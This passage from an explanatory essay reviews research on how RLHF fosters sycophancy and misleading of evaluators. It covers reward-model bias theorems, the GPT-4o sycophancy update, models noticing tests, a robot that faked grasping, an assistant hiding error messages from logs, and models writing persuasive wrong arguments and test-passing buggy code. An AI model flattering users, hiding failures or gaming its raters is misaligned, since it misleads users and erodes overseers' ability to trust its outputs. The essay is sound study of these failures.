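Only *mixed pairs*, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction, directly affect whether agreement outscores correction. Shapira and colleagues convert the raters' preference on each mixed pair into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is now the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer, and then average the log-odds across pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the mean reward gap.

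Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs without producing a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only once in 100. Agreeing answers then win about 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, because the formula gives a very low score to an answer that loses 99 times in 100. Under weak optimization, these raters would make the system slightly less sycophantic.

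Real choices don't fit the formula exactly, and the result holds only if the error is small enough. If every preference on a mixed pair lies between 30 and 70 per cent, both in the raters' choices and in the reward model's predictions, a 55-to-45 bias guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than about four percentage points on average. With larger errors, the gap can become negative. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07.

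The bias is a preference for answers that agree with what the user already believes. Balancing the questions doesn't remove it, because raters might prefer agreement both with a user who exaggerates a medicine's risks and with one who dismisses them. The standard quality check, which measures whether raters agree with one another, doesn't reveal the bias if they share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from shared working conditions.

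The 55-to-45 split is invented, but some measured preferences are close to it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model flag answers in three collections of human preferences that agreed with the user when they should have challenged them. When only one of two answers was flagged, raters chose it about 55 per cent of the time in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, 58 per cent in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and 50 per cent in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. These numbers are somewhat uncertain, because other language models agreed only moderately with the first about which answers to flag.

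Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter people, partly because the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. They also warn that a reward model could learn from those cases to reward agreement in general. If optimization works as the theorem describes, even a weak preference is enough to cause problems on questions where the system is uncertain.

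### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the chatbot any further. In *best-of-N* sampling, the system writes $N$ answers to a question and the user gets the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for this method:

$$\text{change in } g = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ becomes tiny for all but the top-scoring answers. Unlike the formula for training, this one describes the method exactly, as long as no answers tie for first place.

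When the user gets the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction. A system that agrees 30 per cent of the time then gives the user a correction only if all $N$ answers are corrections. With four answers, the chance of that is $0.7^4$, or 24 per cent, so the user gets agreement 76 per cent of the time. For a system that starts at 1 per cent, four answers raise agreement to about 4 per cent. In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the effect is smaller.

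### What the reward models preferred

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions with known answers. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the system's first answer by asking, "Are you sure?"

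For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. That share was slightly larger when the user challenged the system, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

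On most prompts, the correction scored higher than agreement. The share of prompts on which agreement scored higher is also uncertain, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles of answer, and the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging tone more than the agreement. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, about the system's favourite colour, contains no false belief to correct.

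They then tested whether this tilt predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, and ran best-of-N on a different language model without the special instructions. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell where correction had. This is partly expected, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winning answers. But the test does show that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to answers that another model gives on its own.

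That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. Sycophancy can increase overall even if the reward favours correction on most questions. Suppose the reward favours agreement by 0.2 on 35 per cent of questions, where the system initially agrees 30 per cent of the time. On the rest, the reward favours correction by 0.2, and the system initially agrees 1 per cent of the time. At a $\beta$ of 5, overall agreement rises from 11 to 19 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent can fall by at most one percentage point.

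Results from complete training runs are more mixed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The models already had at least 92 per cent of their post-stage sycophancy before preference training began, so most of it came from elsewhere. These results are consistent with the theorem, which permits change in either direction and takes the starting rate as given.

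Human raters may have had little to do with those results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT models judged the answers for Tülu 3, one of the three, and for about half the preference data of another, OLMo 3. For nearly all the rest of OLMo 3's data, the developers treated a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's. These runs are therefore better evidence about preference training in general than about bias in people.

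### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy. They look for the policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy did, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the fully optimized one. There is exactly one such policy, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

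In the worked example, the penalty is 0.2 at every $\beta$, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30 per cent. The penalty does not change the ranking within the corrections or within the agreeing answers, so the system can still learn from raters to be clear or polite. A separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so the paper derives a version with a single penalty for all questions that contain a false belief.

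The proposed penalty only prevents an increase, so the model would still tell 30 per cent of mistaken users that they are right. A developer could choose a larger penalty, and one of 0.6 would reduce agreement to between 5 and 6 per cent at a $\beta$ of 5.

All this depends on a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can endorse a belief by leaving out the main objection, and a detector may not distinguish this from neutrality. If the detector makes systematic errors, training will favour answers that agree in ways it misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will teach the system to contradict users who are right. This is feasible for questions with known answers, but for those the developer could reward the right answer instead.

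Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a small classifier to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a chatbot write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and selected the comment with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the plain reward, but less closely with the penalty.

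Papadatos and Freedman caution that such classifiers can be brittle. Even a good classifier may not be enough, because *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias can redirect optimization towards other biases. For example, a system that is no longer rewarded for agreeing might be rewarded for sounding more certain.

### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kind to the user, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. In that case the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because the user and the rater then have the same beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that feedback from people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic rewards and systems than feedback from independent raters.

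Comparing existing datasets won't show whether people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters do judge such answers, and they favour agreement more than Community Alignment's raters do. But according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, its raters also wrote many of the prompts, including every prompt after the first in a conversation. They were also paid and trained, unlike Chatbot Arena's voters. A better experiment would show the same answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers, and compare their choices.

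### Drift without an evaluator model

All of this can happen even if the system has no information about its raters. In best-of-N sampling the network doesn't change, so it cannot have learned anything about the evaluator, yet the answers that reach users can become much more sycophantic. Only the reward model predicts what raters will prefer. Training changes the network, but under the formula it only makes some existing answers more common and others rarer. If a base policy decided whether to agree by tossing a weighted coin, its rate of agreement would rise from 30 to 54 per cent in the same way.

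A chatbot that agrees more after RLHF has drifted towards approval, but a simple habit of agreeing could cause the same drift. Drift alone therefore doesn't establish the fourth premise, that predicting the evaluator well requires a model of the evaluator.

Sycophancy grew in OLMo 3 although no rater had rewarded it. Blank and colleagues asked the model factual questions and then pushed back on its correct answers. It gave in 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards. They found no explicit examples of giving in among the training pairs. However, the larger model that supplied many of the preferred answers gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller model that supplied the rejected ones. When they trained only on pairs from these two models, OLMo 3 gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it gave in 0.6 per cent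 of the time. OLMo 3 took on a tendency of the model whose answers it learned to prefer, and those pairs involved no rater whose beliefs it could have predicted.

A trained policy carries some information about its evaluator. Anyone who can compare the odds of two answers before and after ideal training can calculate the difference in their rewards. In the worked example, a 2.7-fold increase in the odds at a $\beta$ of 5 implies a reward gap of 0.2. A general habit of agreeing is enough to store that single number. If the raters favoured agreement about diets but correction about astronomy, the network would need to distinguish those subjects to reach the optimum. More irregular errors would require more information about the evaluator, but the theorem doesn't determine how much of it a real network acquires.

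## What sycophancy shows

If training on approval teaches AI systems to predict their evaluators, sycophancy should be one of the first results. Sycophancy includes flattery, emotional validation, and agreement with false beliefs. A system can produce some kinds without information about anyone, but others require it to guess about the person in the conversation.

### What each kind requires

| Kind of sycophancy | Example | What the system has to infer about the user |
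|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | The user blames summer on the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the system agrees | Nothing if the user states the claim, or a likely belief if the user only hints at it |
| Matching an opinion | The user describes their politics and asks about taxes, and the system gives the answer such a person would favour | Which opinions go with that description |
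| Giving way under challenge | The user asks "Are you sure?" and the system drops a correct answer | That the user disagrees |
| Flattery | The system praises every poem it sees | Nothing |
| Moral validation | The system tells the user they were right in a quarrel | Which person in the story is the user |

An AI system can tell users they were morally right without having much insight into them. Yang and colleagues used the ELEPHANT benchmark, which includes 1,591 pairs of stories. One story in each pair comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the other retells it from the opposing side. To side with the narrator both times, a system only has to recognize who is speaking.

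The last column of the table is about the user who wrote the prompt, but the evaluator in training is often someone else, such as a paid rater with no stake in the conversation. Evidence that a system tracks the user's views therefore doesn't establish that it tracks the rater's.

### Agreement with stated opinions

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether language models repeat a user's opinions. As Yang and colleagues describe the test, a user gives their personal background and core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the system supports. The questions come from politics, philosophy and research on language processing. A system that ignored this information about the user would agree with them about half the time.

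Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez's team also found that large models agreed with users straight after pretraining, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. No rater had scored those pretrained models, so their model of people didn't come from feedback. They had presumably learned from human text that someone who describes conservative politics usually goes on to express conservative views, and a larger network should be better at picking up such patterns.

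Later results vary. According to Yao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in large pretrained versions of Google's PaLM, and fine-tuning on instructions increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the Perez test on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. When Yang and colleagues ran the test on three recent open models, the pretrained versions agreed with the user on 71 to 72 per cent of questions and the finished versions on 92 to 94 per cent. In OLMo 3, the largest increase, 11.7 percentage points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so raters' preference for agreement is unlikely to be its direct cause.

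### Raters and reward models in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for sycophancy in more ordinary conversations and examined whether human preferences partly caused it. The study tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

All five assistants adjusted their answers to the user. They gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it. When the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, and Llama 2 was the worst affected. If the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the real author when asked. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

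To find out what raters had rewarded, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthfulness. If two answers were otherwise equal, raters would therefore choose the one that matched the user's beliefs at most about 56 times in 100. This preference is weak, but Shapira and colleagues showed that optimization can enlarge a weak preference.

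Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison was rather unfair, because the corrections gave no explanation and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore makes the predictable errors that premise 3 requires.

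Human crowd-workers judged the same kind of pair without internet access, with five workers per pair. They mostly chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the system endorsed fewer wrong answers and repeated fewer false attributions. But false attributions and biased feedback both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) had probably contributed.

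The reward model could also choose truthful answers more often than it usually did. It chose more of them when the researchers put an explicit request for truthful answers before the conversation. Its scores apparently depended on what the user seemed to want, and most users don't start by asking for truthful answers.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday,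 a process that took about 24 hours.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 1 point above agreement, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 1.5 points above correction. If the user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, correction leads by 0.5. A change that raises their share to 35 per cent leaves correction ahead by about 0.1. A second change of the same size raises their share to 50 per cent and puts agreement ahead by 0.25.

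OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The update's results on other behavioural tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. Such trials measure side-by-side preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just used the same kind of rating as a reward in training the update, so the trial was not an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

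A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

This signal came from users' own ratings of the answers, so predicting a user's reaction meant predicting the evaluator's. That makes GPT-4o unusually good evidence for the argument. Even so, the model could have earned more approval by being warmer to everyone, without inferring what any particular person believed. Fuelling a user's anger requires detecting it, but angry messages are usually easy to recognize.

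### What agreeable answers do to users

Answers that users like can still be bad for them. Yang and colleagues summarize studies in which sycophantic models reduced people's prosocial intentions, made them more dependent on the model, misled novices solving problems, and increased extreme attitudes and overconfidence. Users usually give a thumbs-up soon after the answer. Someone who is told they were right in a quarrel with a friend might give one and then never apologize, and the reward would not reflect the damage to the friendship.

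On average, users seem to prefer sycophantic answers only modestly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in four datasets and found that the preferred ones were slightly more often socially sycophantic, meaning they validated people or protected their self-image.

### Newer systems

Some developers report that sycophancy is declining. Anthropic says it is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But slightly more of Sonnet 5's replies are what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A general shift away from agreement could produce both changes without making the model any better at telling when a user is right.

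Models also increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had an automated judge read transcripts of behavioural tests and evidence about the model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the judge linked a specific choice by the model to its awareness of being tested, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A low sycophancy score might therefore not predict how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

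### Before any rater is involved

Much of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found on ELEPHANT before preference training came from supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained versions of their three models scored between 41 and 53 per cent, and the fine-tuned versions between about 75 and 84 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

Raters may still have shaped those examples indirectly. Frontier models, which had been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of them. A new model could learn flattery by imitating an older one that raters had rewarded for it. The raters' approval would then partly explain the new model's flattery, but the new model would have had no evaluator to predict.

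Yao and colleagues separated two behaviours that earlier studies had often treated as one. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families, with and without an opening sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how much the sentence reduced the right answer's lead over the suggested one, in log-odds. If the right answer leads B by 3, the odds in its favour are about 20 to 1. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 lowers those odds to about 2.7 to 1, so the model still answers correctly. If the lead were only 1.5, the same suggestion would make the model switch to B.

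A model that is more confident in its initial answers will change fewer of them, even if it gives the user's suggestion just as much weight. Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer by about 2 to 20, so counting changed answers can make a finished model look more independent than it is.

Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But some of what looks like deference is a response to seeing the letter B in the prompt. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

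The result was different in conversations. When the user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept the answer, and all the later versions dropped it more often. Tülu 3 dropped correct answers most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced the rate. When the user named an alternative, the later versions switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of questions, and most switched nearly as often when their confidence had been high as when it had been low. This behaviour requires a system only to detect the objection.

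This conflicts with another of Yang and colleagues' results. Their pretrained models scored 59 to 78 per cent for sycophancy under pushback, and the scores fell after supervised fine-tuning. The pushback escalated from a simple objection to arguments with citations, and a language model graded the free-form answers. The pretrained models may have been responding to the arguments, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

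### The user and the rater

Suppose raters approve of whichever answer matches their own beliefs. Three systems then respond to a yes/no question as follows:

| Who is mistaken | Truthful system | System that agrees with the user | System that predicts the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| Only the user | True answer | False answer | True answer |
| Only the raters | True answer | True answer | False answer |
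| The user and the raters | True answer | False answer | False answer |

If only the user is mistaken, agreeing with the user loses the raters' approval, so sycophancy would suggest that the system predicts the raters badly. If only the raters are mistaken, a system that predicts them gives a well-informed user a false answer. A standard sycophancy test wouldn't detect this because the system isn't agreeing with anyone in the conversation.

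The second row changes if raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Their verdicts would then depend on the user's opinion, so the system would have to track that opinion to predict which answer they would favor, and it would end up agreeing with the user. Modeling the user can therefore be part of modeling the rater.

Verdicts seem to depend on the user's opinion more in some settings than in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied comparisons in which the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers judged as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

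Perhaps people like agreement most when their own conduct is being discussed. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison.

The same researchers tested whether systems use information about a particular user. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and gave them to 14 models. A profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different invented user, while a long impersonal text slightly lowered it. The models seem to respond partly to who the user is and partly to the presence of any personal conversation.

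### Why raters might favour agreement

If raters approve of agreement out of politeness, a system only has to identify the user's view to win approval. If raters share a misconception, the system has to know that misconception even when the user doesn't mention it. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the user always stated the misconception, so the results can't separate these explanations. Showing raters the same kinds of answer to a neutral question would help, because they would no longer have a polite reason to prefer the false answer but would still prefer it if they shared the misconception.

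Raters' working conditions could also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful or distressing work might gradually change what raters prefer, perhaps towards answers that open with strong emotional validation. It defines a *rater state shift* as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition during the work, and a *rater state confound* as a recorded choice that reflects this condition instead of a stable judgement of the answers. If $p_s$ is the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers a given answer, the reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data:

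$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_s[p_s]$$

Suppose a third of the choices come from raters under strain, who choose the more validating answer 65 per cent of the time, while other raters choose it 50 per cent of the time. Across all the data, the more validating answer will be chosen 55 per cent of the time. The system usually can't tell from a prompt what state a future rater will be in, so the best it can do is learn that average.

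A strained rater might prefer a validating answer whether or not it endorses any of the user's beliefs, so this bias need not involve sycophancy. The bias is so far a hypothesis, but there is a plan to test it. Most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers.

### A direction for agreement inside the network

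Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the internal activations of their three models. They took 450 questions from the Perez test and paired the answer letter that agreed with the user with the letter that didn't. They then subtracted the average activations for the disagreeing letters from the average for the agreeing letters, which gave a direction in activation space. The agreeing letter was A for exactly half the questions, so the direction could not simply represent a preference for one letter.

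Adding this direction to the activations made some models more sycophantic in open-ended answers. On a 100-point scale, the average score rose from 23 to about 50 in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but it barely changed in OLMo 3.

A network has to relate an answer to the user's stated view to tell agreement from disagreement, so it must have some information about the user. But the direction only distinguishes two kinds of answer. It doesn't identify what a user believes, and the method doesn't involve a rater. The direction may also partly track a warm tone, because the training datasets that scored highest on it tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun".

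In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones, so preference training may well strengthen it. But the training probably doesn't create the direction. Yao and colleagues report that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a sycophancy direction very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, and that it remained unchanged in the finished model.

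## Training that rewards misleading the evaluator

Sycophancy exploits what a person already believes or wants to hear. Training can also reward a system for exploiting what its evaluator can't see or check. An early case came from the project that popularized RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people to compare short clips of their behaviour. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017). The evaluators couldn't judge depth from the video, and the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines as a visual guide.

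The robot started out moving at random and had not been trained on any text about people or cameras. At some point its hand happened to be in a position that looked like a grasp. People preferred the clips showing that position, so training made it more common. The robot misled its evaluators even though the only information it had about them was that this position scored well.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

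In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in general when raters have only partial information. In their model, each behaviour of the system has a true value, $G$. The rater sees only part of the behaviour, perhaps a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the expected value under that belief, $G_{\text{obs}}$. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, so it favours whatever looks most valuable to the rater.

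The rater can err in either direction:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the amount by which the rater overestimates the result, and $E^-$ the amount by which the rater underestimates it. If $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are a policy's average true value and average apparent value, and bars mark averages of the errors, it follows that

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

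If RLHF prefers some policy to the one that is really best, the preferred policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. This means the rater overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, in which the system looks better than the best policy and the rater overestimates it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which the system gives up true value so that the rater underestimates it less. Their main theorem is that a policy RLHF wrongly prefers must show at least one of these failures if the same events always produce the same observations.

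Overjustification is less intuitive, because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser learns exactly how much the student did, but the two of them have no time left to plan what to do next.

### An installation that fails silently

One of the paper's examples can produce both failures. An assistant installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install a second piece of software. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also hide error messages from the rater, who reads only the log. A hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5 because the user dislikes not being told.

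Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks the two are equally likely will give the log their average, −2. If the log shows a failure, the total is −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2 points but lowers the actual total by 1.

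| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs both, with errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs both, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would train the system to hide the errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because someone who put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six would rate a silent log below an honest report of failure.

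But a rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the second installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the driver and collect its 1 point. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. The same rater values attempting the installation, with errors shown in the log, at −2.5, which is its true average value. RLHF would therefore train the assistant to make the attempt. The assistant would give up 3.5 points on average to avoid appearing to hide a failure, which is called overjustification.

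Lang and colleagues also ran the training on this example with a simulated rater, and the learner switched from hiding errors to showing them in the log exactly where the theory predicted. In a problem this small, the learner only has to estimate how well each action scores. It doesn't need to represent the rater's beliefs, even though those beliefs determine which action scores highest.

Lang and colleagues model raters as fairly consistent judges who calculate expected values, and they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those in their theory. They also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for what the rater can see. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none. The modified version needs the rater's exact beliefs as an input. For real raters, someone would have to specify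 or learn those beliefs, which would add a model of people to the training process.

### Readers and programmers with a few minutes each

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training leads models to mislead real people, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a language model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes every test for the problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

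The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

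People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
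|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after RLHF. They took at least as much care as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests.

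Here the system's outputs caused many of the rater errors, whereas in the example of the rater who is wrong about 100 questions in 1,000, the errors exist before the system answers. Before RLHF, the system's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more coherent, and the evidence the system invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

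Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted grew much less than under the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

AI systems could produce these results without modeling the rater. Training makes coherent arguments more common if they score well, whether the answer is right or wrong, just as it does with agreement. Similarly, a program that handles simple inputs but fails on complicated ones can pass the two easiest tests in training, and will often pass the simple tests a person writes in ten minutes. Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict the raters' tests, but a general habit of handling easy cases would have the same effect.

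One objection is that three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage. Wen and colleagues reply that earlier studies used similar limits, and that the anonymous users whose votes companies rely on may spend only about a minute. They agree that researchers should test both more and less capable raters, as well as feedback more detailed than "right" or "wrong".

### A dispute over the reading experiment

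In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), who had wanted to build on the study, raised a more serious objection. They examined the study's code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In training it received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for 88.6 per cent of the training examples. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they couldn't check an argument against it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

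They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model that could take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

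Chandna and colleagues published a version of their critique with a reply from the original researchers. The researchers defend the missing passages as a deliberate imitation of raters who have no time to check a long source, and note that popular training software often shortens texts. They add that nobody instructed or trained the models to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these limits, and that a company would treat them as bugs.

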